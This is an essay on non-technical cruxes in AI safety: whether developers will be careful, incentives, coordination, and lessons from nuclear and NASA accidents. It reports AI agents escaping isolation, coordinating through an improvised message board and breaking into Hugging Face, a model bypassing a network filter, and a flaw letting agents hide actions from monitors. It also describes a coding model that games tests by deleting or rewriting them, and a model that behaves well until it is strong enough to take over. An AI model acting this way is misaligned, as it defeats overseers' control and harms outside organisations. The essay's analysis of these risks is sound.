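# Non-technical cruxes in AI safety: what people assume about developers, incentives and coordination

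## What a non-technical crux is and where the question came from

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Much of the work concerns existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists four sources of catastrophic risk: failure to control powerful AI systems, misuse by malicious actors, war between great powers, and permanent authoritarian rule. Researchers disagree widely about how likely these catastrophes are.

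Disagreements about the danger of AI are partly about the technology and partly about people, including whether AI companies will take care and keep their promises, and whether governments will act before it is too late. Two researchers can agree completely about how AI systems work and still estimate the danger very differently because they expect people to behave differently. A non-technical crux is a belief about human conduct that someone's estimate of the danger depends on.

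### What makes a belief a crux

*Crux*, a wiki entry by Bensinger, Raemon and gjm on the web forum LessWrong, defines a crux for a belief B as another belief C such that changing one's mind about C would also change one's mind a lot about B. For example, a crux for the belief that it is raining might be "I'm not dreaming", since a person who found out they were dreaming would also stop believing that it was raining.

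Many disagreements fail this test. Suppose two colleagues disagree about whether the head of an AI company is sincere when he talks about safety, but both think competition will determine what he does, whatever he believes. Their disagreement isn't a crux, because neither would change their estimate of the danger if they changed their mind about his sincerity. To check whether a disagreement is a crux, each person can imagine learning that the other is right and ask whether their own estimate would change.

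Whether a belief is a crux varies from person to person, because its effect on another belief depends on what else the person believes. Cruxes also vary in size. A belief that would shift someone's estimated probability of catastrophe from 50% to 10% is a bigger crux than one that would shift it to 45%.

### Technical and non-technical cruxes

A technical crux is a belief about how AI systems work, for example about whether a given way of training produces a dangerous flaw, or whether anyone can detect the flaw before the system is in use. A non-technical crux is a belief about how people, organisations or states will behave. If engineers could detect the flaw, there would still be questions about whether anyone will look for it, and whether those who find it will repair its cause or merely patch it, removing only the visible symptom. Another question is whether they will hold back a profitable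 product in the meantime, and whether their competitors will do the same.

One very common belief, that people will correct failures as they go, is partly technical and partly non-technical. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, put it first among his reasons for expecting advanced AI to turn out safe in *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), an interview by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. Asya Bergal, one of his interviewers, reprinted the passage in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (2020). Shah reasoned that if AI improves gradually, people can correct a system while it is in use, and that systems will probably fail in survivable ways before they fail in fatal ones. He added that "presumably we will learn from that and not just hack around it". His earlier claims are about the technology and its pace, but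 this last one is about people, and no discovery about neural networks could establish it.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two parts interact. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that dangerous failures will appear early, in small and visible form, and a 50% chance that developers will then repair the causes. The chance that correction works is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. If this person becomes convinced that developers are diligent and raises the 50% to 90%, the chance that correction works rises to 0.72, so the belief about developers was a crux. For someone who gives early and visible failures only a 10% chance, the same change raises it from 0.05 to 0.09. That person could fully accept that developers are diligent and remain about as worried as before.

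An argument about human conduct may fail to persuade someone without being a bad argument. *A taxonomy of Cruxes* describes a person who would not give up a conclusion after changing their mind about only one of two propositions. Many of the most worried researchers seem to be in this position. Bergal had the impression that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation known for expecting disaster, generally believe that human-level AI will arrive fast and perhaps suddenly, and that people will have incentives to hack around problems and redeploy. Evidence that a company repairs its faults properly may hardly change such a researcher's estimate of the risk, since they think there will be no time for repairs anyway. The conduct of companies still matters to them, because they would have to change their mind about both propositions to give up the conclusion.

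The pace of progress also depends on non-technical factors. Adam Gleave, whom Bergal and her colleagues also interviewed, saw little reason to expect a sudden jump, partly because well-funded organisations were already spending billions on computing power. He allowed that an "AI winter", a period in which funding dries up, could change this, because hardware would keep improving while nobody used it fully, and progress might then jump when funding returned. If he is right, the "technical" half of Shah's reason depends in part on how investors behave. It makes sense to separate the technical and non-technical parts of a mixed belief like this one and test each against the relevant evidence.

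### The 2019 diagram and the missing crux

The idea of listing non-technical cruxes began as a complaint about a list of technical ones. In August 2019, Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published a diagram, in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, of the hypotheses that divided researchers on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to reliably do, or at least try to do, what its overseer intends. They wanted to show which beliefs each argument depended on.

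Almost all of the hypotheses in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* are about machines. Examples include whether the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches any human at almost every economically relevant mental task, will behave like a single agent pursuing a goal, whether present methods of machine learning will scale to AGI, and whether a catastrophic failure will be overwhelmingly hard to recognise in advance. Human conduct has a minor role. Under "creeping failure", Cottier and Shah wrote that at each small step in the adoption of AI the economic incentives could outweigh the problems, so that people come to rely on a system that may collapse or drift from their values. One approach in the paper's diagram is to use feedback loops to correct course along the way, but none of the hypotheses addresses whether the people in charge would do so.

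A reader raised this in the comments. He was by all appearances Michael Aird, who wrote online as MichaelA and was gathering such debates for his *Collection of discussions of key cruxes related to AI safety/alignment* (2020). The comment quotes an interview with Shah that AI Impacts published on 31 October 2019, so it was written after that date.

Aird observed that the diagram was "technical" in two respects. First, it covered accidents with AI but not deliberate misuse or the ways AI might increase other dangers, such as nuclear war. He thought this limit was reasonable but would have stated it more openly. Second, even for accidents, the diagram omitted human factors that affect whether they happen. As an example, he proposed the hypothesis that AI researchers will be "cautious/sensible/competent" by default.

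Aird gave reasons for thinking that people disagreed about it. Shah expected researchers to correct safety problems, and institutions to be careful because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. Aird's impression was that many people at MIRI instead feared developers would patch problems without dealing with the risk. He also thought many would argue that institutions will take too little care because they would suffer only part of the harm from extinction, while the benefit of preventing it goes to every country and every later generation. He then connected the point to the diagram. Technical facts affect how easily people could, in theory, correct course as they go, while non-technical facts affect how far anyone can rely on them to do so.

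A developer can have one of the qualities Aird's three adjectives describe without the others. Caution concerns what people want to avoid. A cautious laboratory may still lack good sense and worry about the wrong dangers, or lack competence and cause the accident it feared. Evidence that developers care about safety therefore settles only part of his hypothesis.

The evidence in the comment was also uneven. Aird could quote a summary of what Shah had said for the hopeful side, but he had only an impression of MIRI's view. Bergal reported the same view of MIRI in April 2020, also as an impression. Their accounts make it likely that this disagreement existed, but they are weaker evidence for what MIRI's researchers would have said in their own words.

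Aird asked for either an expanded diagram or a separate post doing the same for non-technical cruxes. One of the diagram's authors, most likely Cottier, replied that this seemed "like a real crux" and that it would be good to expand in that direction, and mentioned people already working on larger models. He was more doubtful about misuse and the wider effects of AI. He suspected that too little had been written for a map to make much progress, and that someone might first have to lay out the best arguments, though he admitted he might be misjudging the field. Aird agreed that the literature was thin but thought this would just make the job shorter. That July, he published a much broader set of questions for the organisation Convergence Analysis, *Crucial questions for longtermists* (2020), addressed to people who give great weight to the far future.

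Bergal's article gives a separate reason to think Aird had found a real gap. Her group had interviewed five researchers who were relatively hopeful about AI: Shah, Gleave, Paul Christiano, Ernest Davis and Robin Hanson. Most of them were technical researchers, and she was struck by how little of their reasoning drew on technical knowledge of safety problems. She thought economists or sociologists might be better able to assess several of their reasons. Five people chosen for their optimism cannot show how common such reasoning is. Her category is also wider than the non-technical crux, since it includes a claim about how babies learn. But one of her examples is the same as Aird's, that AI researchers are likely to stop and correct a broken system rather than hack around the fault. Shah himself told the interviewers that whether the AI community would handle problems by default felt like an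 important crux between him and others.

### Optimists and pessimists

In this debate, an optimist is someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely on the present course, and a pessimist is someone who thinks it is likely. The labels describe answers to that question rather than temperaments, and they mislead when the question is left out. In AI Impacts' interview, Shah gave an "extremely rough" chance of about 90% that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against humans, even if the people then concerned with the long-term future did nothing further. That made him an optimist by the standards of the field. Aird, commenting on Bergal's article, pointed out that this left a chance of about 10% that things would go wrong, and worried that readers would take "optimist" to mean someone who saw nothing to worry about. He cited a story about the physicist Isidor Rabi, who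 heard Enrico Fermi put the "remote possibility" of a nuclear chain reaction at ten percent and objected that ten percent is not remote if it means we may die of it.

The pessimists' best-known statements often answer a different question from Shah's. MIRI's *The Problem* gives human extinction as the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, with anything like the field's current understanding or methods. A reader could accept this conditional claim and still expect humanity to survive because governments will prevent anyone from building such a system. Shah's 10% figure leaves out misuse and war. Comparing it directly with MIRI's expectation of extinction therefore exaggerates some of their disagreement and hides the rest.

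One person can therefore be an optimist about technology and a pessimist about institutions. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) comes close to this position. It finds some truth in the ideas that safety will improve as developers put more resources into it and that people will pay for safety once AI does critical work. But it warns against relying on existing systems alone to make AI safe, because markets and institutions adapt slowly and AI moves fast.

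The reverse combination also exists. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* treats catastrophe as highly likely on the default path, then sets out research questions whose answers might help prevent it. The paper does not predict that governments will act well. But governance research makes little sense to someone who is sure that governance will fail, so the paper must assume at least some chance that institutions can prevent a catastrophe that the technology, left to itself, will not.

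### The assumptions in dispute

No short list of cruxes will capture every disagreement about AI risk. *The Crux List*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), collects questions where changing your mind could plausibly change your estimate of the chance of catastrophe. He could not reduce the list to a few core questions, and he took this as a sign of how the problem is structured. The assumptions about human conduct are a more manageable subset, though they depend on one another. For example, someone who is certain that developers will be careful has less need for governments to step in, while someone who has given up on companies may see governments as the only hope. An optimist about human conduct would agree with most of the following assumptions.

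1. Developers, the companies and state projects that build the most capable AI systems, will be careful without anyone making them.
2. Organisations that try to be careful can in fact prevent serious accidents.
3. Developers' rewards favour safety, even though much of the harm from a catastrophe would be an externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who decide.
4. Companies will keep their voluntary commitments, which are public promises about future conduct that no law enforces, even when keeping them becomes expensive.
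5. Governments and the public will respond to danger in time, perhaps after a warning shot, a harmful but survivable event that shows a larger danger to be real.
6. Rival companies can agree to slow down, and so get out of a race in which being first pays so well that each side gives up some safety for speed.
7. States can agree to restrain a technology, which takes coordination (each acting on the expectation that the others will do their part) and usually verification, the means by which one party can check that another keeps an agreement.

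## Whether AI developers will be careful without being made to

A careful developer wants to avoid a harm, believes it can happen, and gives up enough time, money and sales to prevent it. Anyone who expects developers to be careful by default expects all three. But a developer can easily meet one of these conditions without the others, and people often take evidence of one as evidence of the rest.

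### Wanting, believing and spending

Almost nobody who builds AI wants to cause a catastrophe, but someone who thinks the danger is science fiction has no reason to guard against it. Rohin Shah, the optimist of the 2019 interviews, now leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. He described how researchers there had changed their minds about safety in an interview that Wiblin recorded in December 2025 and 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, published in 2026. DeepMind used to ask them what had changed their minds, and Shah remembered all but one naming some advance in what AI could do, such as GPT-4. They presumably wanted to avoid a catastrophe before then too, so the advances had changed their beliefs about how likely one was.

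Developers may also believe their systems are dangerous but not care enough about avoiding the harm. A founder might think there is a one in twenty chance that her system will kill everyone and build it anyway, because she can't bear to see a rival build it first.

A company may spend on safety even if it has no wish to be careful and doesn't believe AI could cause a catastrophe. Shah told Wiblin and Harris (2023), in *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, that getting models to do good things and not bad things had become something of a bottleneck for useful products. Such a company would pay for that work to have something to sell, though it would probably concentrate on faults that customers notice.

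Shah's own employer, Google, may want safety and believe the risks are real without devoting enough resources to addressing them. He says that AI companies care about safety, but advises outsiders to think of them as apathetic. Gemini, Google's main AI model, has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, including speed and fluency in many languages, and a change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly interfere with the others. The company can therefore make only a few safety improvements at a time, however many its staff propose.

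Suppose a developer would gain G from a step that it thinks has a probability p of causing a loss L. It should hold back if p × L is greater than G. If it counts the loss as 100 times the gain, it should hold back whenever p is above 1%. A developer that puts p at 5% should therefore stop, while one that puts it at 0.1% should go ahead, even though both consider the loss equally bad. The first developer may still fail to stop if nobody in the company has the time or authority to act on that conclusion.

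### Shah's argument

In 2019, Shah told AI Impacts that the chance of avoiding extinction was roughly 90%. In the comments under Bergal's post about the interview, he wrote that he might have said 80% or 95% at another time of day, but doubted he would have said 70% or 99%.

Shah's argument starts from developers' interest in their own survival, since an AI that destroys humanity would destroy its makers too. He therefore thought the common comparison to nuclear weapons failed, because each side in a nuclear standoff gains from being able to threaten the other. He could imagine the United States and China each believing that the first to build AGI "just wins the universe", and this worried him a little, but even then he expected the fear of extinction to make both sides a good deal less reckless. He also doubted that there would be a single point at which one side won, since he expected AI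 to improve continuously and shift the balance of power gradually.

His next reason, which he called the biggest, was gradual progress. He meant that AI would improve in small steps, though perhaps quickly, with a system twice as capable as a human followed by one three times as capable rather than ten thousand times. He believed an AI would almost certainly have to deceive people to wipe them out, and he would be very surprised if no earlier system had tried to deceive anyone in a way that people noticed and survived. He put the chance of doom at 70% or perhaps more if AI went from below human level to far above it within a week, though he admitted that he could hardly picture such a world.

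The last premise is that researchers who see a fault will fix its cause and not just patch it. Shah's evidence was that a large amount of research followed when someone noticed that AI systems treated some groups of people unfairly. Companies kept using the systems in the meantime, which he thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm. This example is fairly weak support for the premise. A fault can remain despite a great deal of research on it, and the example doesn't show what companies do when a proper repair means withdrawing the product. Shah said that historical case studies, or studies of how AI researchers deal with problems, could change his mind.

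### His view in the 2026 interview

Shah still thinks that a catastrophe caused by AI with goals of its own is plausible but unlikely. He finds no argument strong enough to make it the default expectation, and he still expects people to see many of the problems in advance and act on them. He now adds the qualification that a system that knows it is too weak to take over might behave well until it is strong enough, so safety methods would have to keep working across a threshold that nobody can safely test beforehand. He takes little comfort from the good behaviour of present models, since he thinks they are not yet capable enough to raise the problems that worried him.

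He has also become less willing to trust developers without outside oversight. In 2019 he thought things would probably be fine if the AI safety field vanished and only conscientious AI researchers were left. In the later interview he wants outside experts to have real access to the companies, much as central banks monitor commercial banks, and says it is important that somebody is "holding us accountable".

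His account of his own position helps to explain why. His team can only advise. If he thinks a model is unsafe, he tells his manager, Anca Dragan, who can pass on a recommendation not to launch it. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can overrule them both. Shah rejects the idea that his team needs a veto, because he sees its job as giving good information to people who will use it well. In *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety*, a LessWrong discussion of the interview, one reader took him to mean that his team would support a pause if it saw imminent danger. Even if that reading is right, somebody else would have to order the pause. Shah gave the interview on 4 December 2025, before the incidents and pauses of 2026.

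### Objections to each premise

The people building advanced AI may be those who worry least about it. Anyone who thinks it will probably kill everyone has a strong reason not to work on it, so those who stay will tend to think that outcome unlikely. Although they would die with everyone else, they don't expect to. Shah himself suggested in 2019 that researchers at MIRI might accuse AI researchers of motivated reasoning, that is, of ignoring the danger because it suits them. DeepMind's survey partly answers this, because it suggests that researchers' beliefs do respond to what AI can do, even before any disaster. But the survey covered researchers, and the people who decide on launches may be harder to persuade.

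The wish to survive also competes with other motives. Someone who hopes to become enormously powerful, or to go down in history as the inventor of AGI, puts a higher value on the gain G. If they value it at a twentieth of everything they stand to lose, they will accept any risk below 5%. Shah's reply that extinction is worse than losing a race is correct but doesn't settle the matter, because the actual choice is between a small chance of extinction and a large chance of defeat. Most of the loss would also fall on other people, which makes the problem worse.

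Gradual progress helps only if people diagnose the early failures correctly. In 2019, Bergal raised the worry with Shah that developers might see a system behave oddly, blame an unfamiliar input, and release a bigger version with the same flaw. Shah answered that if a system deliberately hid information, people would surely investigate why the information had not come up. He conceded that he had no particular argument that they couldn't miss the problem.

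One difficulty for the third premise is that a patch and a fix can look the same. A coding model rewarded when its program passes a set of tests might learn to delete the tests it fails. Engineers could patch this by blocking the model from deleting files, or fix it by changing the training so that cheating no longer earns rewards. Either way, the model stops deleting tests and the problem seems solved. The difference appears later, when the patched model finds another way to cheat, such as rewriting the tests. Engineers who want a fix may therefore stop at a patch without realising it.

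Patches are also easier to make. Shah says that when a safety problem turns up in a model already in use, Google DeepMind mostly adjusts filters outside the model instead of changing the model itself. Filters are much easier to update, though he adds that they can't solve everything. An optimist can answer that developers will notice a bad patch because the fault will come back, giving them another chance to deal with it. This is reasonable as long as each return of the fault is survivable, so it again depends on gradual progress.

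### The unilateralist's curse

The argument so far has treated developers as if they were one person. In his comments on the 2019 interview, Shah wrote that people tend to be risk-averse about trying new things, that groups seem even more so, and that humanity was therefore unlikely to try something directly fatal. This is plausible for a committee that has to agree before it acts, but any one AI developer can go ahead without the others.

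Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) that arises when several people could each take an action that affects everybody, and each judges separately whether it is a good idea. Whoever overestimates the action's value most decides for all of them. Honest error is enough to cause this, even if everyone means well.

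Suppose a certain step in AI development is dangerous, and each of 10 developers independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe and taking it. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one proceeds is about 65%. To bring the group's risk down to 10%, each developer would have to cut its own chance of error to about 1%. If only three developers were able to take the step, each with the original 10% chance of error, the chance that at least one did so would be about 27%.

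These figures assume that the errors are independent, but real developers read the same papers, hire one another's staff and sometimes use the same outside testers. If their judgements were perfectly correlated, they would all be right or all be wrong, and the chance that anyone proceeds would be 10%. Partial correlation gives a chance between the two. For example, if all ten rely on one shared judgement half the time and judge independently the other half, the chance is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.65, or about 38%.

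However, correlated errors are harder to catch. When errors are independent, most developers will nearly always see a danger that one has missed. The chance that six or more of the ten are wrong at once is about 1 in 7,000, so a binding majority vote would prevent almost every mistake of this kind. When errors are perfectly correlated, all ten developers miss the same dangers, so none can warn the others and the vote is wrong 10% of the time.

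How worrying the curse is depends on how much damage one wrong step can do. If Shah is right about gradual progress, the first developer to misjudge a step will probably cause a failure that everyone survives and can learn from. If a single step can be fatal, it is not enough for most developers to be careful.

### When developers stopped in 2026

The best evidence of care is what developers give up for it. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped valuable work in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. The pause came after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, and after early evidence that an upcoming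 model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its later *Path to Astra* (2026), while smaller-scale training continued. The company described "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring needed computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models used. OpenAI reported these figures itself, but they describe a real sacrifice.

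Anthropic stopped some work in the same month, after its models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. It said in its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. These environments are simulated settings in which models practise tasks. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability teams, according to Qianlong's Chinese news report *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

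OpenAI's second pause was wider, covering training, evaluation and any use of tools by the company's most capable models. It began on 20 September, after a model in training had bypassed a network filter. ChatGPT and the company's other public services kept running. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During that time, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments, and repaired the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked, OpenAI said in a 23 October statement covered by The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

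In late September OpenAI also dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its best model, because it had done worse in safety tests. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) attributes this to the Wall Street Journal. The release had been due in October, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). By November OpenAI was saying it had postponed the release to allow more time to meet its safety criteria. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Customers therefore waited at most about seven weeks longer than planned for a newer model.

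On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying the start of pretraining for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic had decided to demand a higher standard of safety than it could yet meet. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports these details and adds that smaller-scale research continues and that Amodei promised to extend the delay if progress by January is too slow. Anthropic had listed its shares on the stock market eleven days before the announcement, so it had new shareholders when it chose to delay.

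### Fixes or patches?

Most of the measures OpenAI announced in August in response to the July break-in were barriers around its models, such as stronger isolation, tighter network controls and more monitoring. It also said it was improving the systems that score a model's behaviour in training so that they would discourage unsafe conduct, which comes closer to removing a cause.

The September incident is discouraging on this point. Qianlong reports that the training run already penalised escapes of that sort, but the model found a way out anyway. OpenAI then patched the escape route at two separate layers. It also permanently abandoned the run and promised a new one with more work on the model's tendency to overstep its task. We will know whether this fixed the problem only by seeing whether later models stop looking for ways out.

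OpenAI did get better at noticing problems. Its technical report on the July break-in conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In September the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and the alert reached human reviewers three minutes later. This roughly fits Shah's second premise, since a survivable failure was followed by better detection. However, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported on 22 October that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

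### How each side reads the pauses

Optimists mainly argue that developers do stop, which they would not do if they thought only of winning. Two of the leading companies halted their most valuable work several times in four months, even though stopping hurt them and strong competitors were close behind. A model's poor results in internal tests were enough to hold back a flagship product.

A pessimist would say that AI developers pause only briefly, and only after harm has occurred. OpenAI's August and September pauses and Anthropic's August pause all followed incidents. OpenAI's two general pauses lasted two weeks and 11 days, and the company kept selling its products during both.

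The word "only" is too strong. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results, and if Amodei's account is right, no incident prompted Anthropic's November delay. But both decisions came after a summer of break-ins, and it is impossible to say whether either company would have made them otherwise. The companies were also under some outside pressure. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* reported at the time of the September pause that politicians and technology experts were pressing developers to slow down. Shah's 90% figure also assumed that the AI safety field would do nothing further, but the field was still contributing in 2026. Redwood, for example, supplied the outside research that he considers most useful to his own team.

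Stopping after harm is also largely consistent with Shah's argument. He claimed that early failures would be survivable and that people would learn from them, not that developers would foresee every failure. So far the failures have been survivable. That won't reassure someone who expects the first really serious failure to be fatal, since they think stopping afterwards will be too late. The pauses therefore give neither side much reason to change its mind about whether the first really serious failure will be survivable.

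They also concern only two companies, and if one developer's mistake is enough to cause a catastrophe, the least careful developer matters more than either. In the essay announcing Anthropic's delay, Amodei argued that only a law could ensure that companies in general comply.

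## Whether organisations can prevent serious accidents

Organisational reliability is how well an organisation's safety efforts prevent accidents. It differs from carefulness, which is how much the organisation will give up for safety. A hospital with only conscientious nurses can still give patients the wrong drug if two drugs come in nearly identical boxes. Similarly, an AI developer could devote a fifth of its computing power to monitoring and still have a serious accident because the team that saw the warning signs never told the team that could have acted on them.

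Someone who is sure that AI developers care about safety may still expect a catastrophe if they think no organisation could manage this technology. Sociologists and political scientists have argued since the 1980s about whether good management can make dangerous technologies safe.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts of the system can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't easily understand at the time. Tight coupling means that one step follows another quickly, with little slack and no good way to stop halfway. A nuclear plant has both properties. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so staff can take a few days to fix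 a timetabling mistake.

Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The main pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but workers had left the valves on their lines closed after maintenance. A relief valve then opened as designed but stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators thought it had closed. They believed the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. Each fault was minor, but Perrow argued that nobody could have foreseen the combination and that the operators had too little time to work it out.

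He doubted that better management could solve this, because the two properties require opposite ways of organising work. People in a tightly coupled system need to follow drilled procedures under central command, since they have no time to confer, whereas in a complex system the people closest to the trouble need freedom to investigate and improvise. Extra safety devices may not help much either, because each adds another part that can interact with the rest.

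Perrow called such accidents "normal", even if they are rare, because they follow from the way the system is built. He did not think most disasters were like this, and he later blamed several famous ones, including the chemical leak at Bhopal, on managers who had not tried very hard to prevent them.

### Organisations that rarely fail

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to run dangerous systems with very few accidents. They spent time with air traffic controllers and aboard United States Navy aircraft carriers. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987) describes flight decks where very young crews, many of whom leave within a few years, launch and land jets in quick succession on a moving ship.

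Researchers who studied aircraft carriers identified several practices that kept failures rare. Jobs overlapped, so several people watched each landing. The most junior sailor on deck could stop flight operations on seeing a danger, without asking an officer. Crews trained constantly, and leaders rewarded people for reporting their own mistakes. In a story often told in this literature, a sailor reported losing a tool on deck, where a jet engine might have sucked it in. The ship sent its airborne planes to land elsewhere until the crew found the tool, and the sailor received a commendation.

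La Porte and Paula Consolini offered an answer to Perrow's dilemma in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991). They found that the same organisation could switch between ways of working. It followed rank and procedure in quiet periods, but under heavy load authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem. When traffic was heavy, air traffic controllers gathered behind a colleague at his screen to look for anything he had missed. People had also rehearsed their roles for emergencies.

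These researchers did not claim that every organisation could become this reliable. La Porte later described such organisations as unlikely, demanding and at risk. They were expensive to run, outsiders watched them closely, and their members knew nearly everything technical about the work. The researchers also picked organisations with good records, so their studies can't show how many others followed the same practices and still had a disaster.

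### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose United States nuclear weapons because their record seemed to strongly support the high-reliability school. The military had handled thousands of weapons for decades without an accidental nuclear explosion or an accidental war. If Perrow was right, the archives should contain many near misses in which safety measures had failed in unexpected ways.

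Sagan found many close calls with US nuclear weapons. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the base fence, apparently a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm across the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wrongly wired alarm sounded the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots believed war had begun, and an officer stopped them by driving onto the runway.

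Sometimes a safety measure itself created danger. The Air Force kept a B-52 armed with hydrogen bombs circling near its early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, to confirm whether an attack had destroyed the radar. In January 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base, and the conventional explosives in its bombs went off. If the plane had hit the radar, commanders would have lost contact with both at once, as they expected to in a Soviet attack.

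Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow. He also found that the military had learned less from these events than it should have, because people had reasons to hide mistakes and investigators tended to blame individual operators. Defenders of the high-reliability school can reply that none of the near misses led to a war, so the system as a whole must have worked. Sagan attributed much of that outcome to luck. This is hard to settle from the record, because every near miss shows both that one defence failed and that something else stopped the accident.

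### How NASA came to accept a known fault

An organisation can also have a serious accident when nobody hides anything. The sociologist Diane Vaughan showed this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. She found that managers had mostly followed the rules, though she had expected to find them breaking rules under pressure. She called what had happened the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept departures from what they once thought safe.

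The shuttle's booster rockets came in sections, with two rubber O-rings sealing each joint. Hot gas was never supposed to reach the rings, but it had burned part of one on the second flight, in 1981. Vaughan found that engineers and managers went through the same sequence again and again:

1. Engineers found damage that the design did not predict.
2. They formally acknowledged that the risk had risen.
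3. They reviewed the evidence, including tests in which a ring still sealed after worse damage.
4. They formally accepted the risk, which widened the range of damage they considered normal.
5. The shuttle flew and returned safely, and this seemed to confirm their judgement.

The damage grew worse in 1984 and 1985. After the coldest launch up to then, when the joints were at about 53°F (12°C), engineers found that gas had blown past the main ring in two places. Later in 1985 they found that a main ring had failed completely on another flight. Managers then imposed a formal restriction on launches but waived it for every flight that followed.

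On the evening before Challenger's last launch, forecasters expected the temperature to fall far below freezing overnight. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, recommended against launching below 53°F. NASA managers objected that gas had also got past a sealing ring on a warm day, and the engineers couldn't prove that cold was the cause. Thiokol's managers talked privately and withdrew the recommendation. Years of successful flights with damaged rings had made the damage seem acceptable, and the engineers had to show that this launch would be different.

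NASA reorganised its safety work after the Challenger disaster. In 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, because a piece of insulating foam had struck the wing during launch. Foam had broken off on many earlier flights, and managers had come to regard this as a maintenance problem.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that one of OpenAI's teams had seen an agent reach the internet without permission in late May, and had also seen an agent use an improvised message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert about the message board on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop.

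On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. The security team closed one route, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume. The rebuild happened to erase the message board, but the people leading the response did not know it existed or why it mattered. The agents had a new board by 8 July, and from 11 to 13 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its own data. An internal alert on 19 July started the investigation that led OpenAI to its own agents. Willison (2026) adds in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had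 already revoked them. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, about eight weeks after its staff first saw agents on the internet.

OpenAI blamed the models' behaviour, missing safeguards and its own handling of early warnings. It already had a monitoring system that read models' written reasoning, but had not applied it to these tests. It later estimated that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about who must respond to a warning, who can stop a test and who can approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

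METR and Redwood Research conducted an unpaid, external investigation, but they did not examine OpenAI's management. Their agreement with the company covered the agents' behaviour, almost entirely between 7 and 13 July. It excluded the safeguards, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and the planned remedies (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The public account of what went wrong inside the company therefore comes largely from OpenAI.

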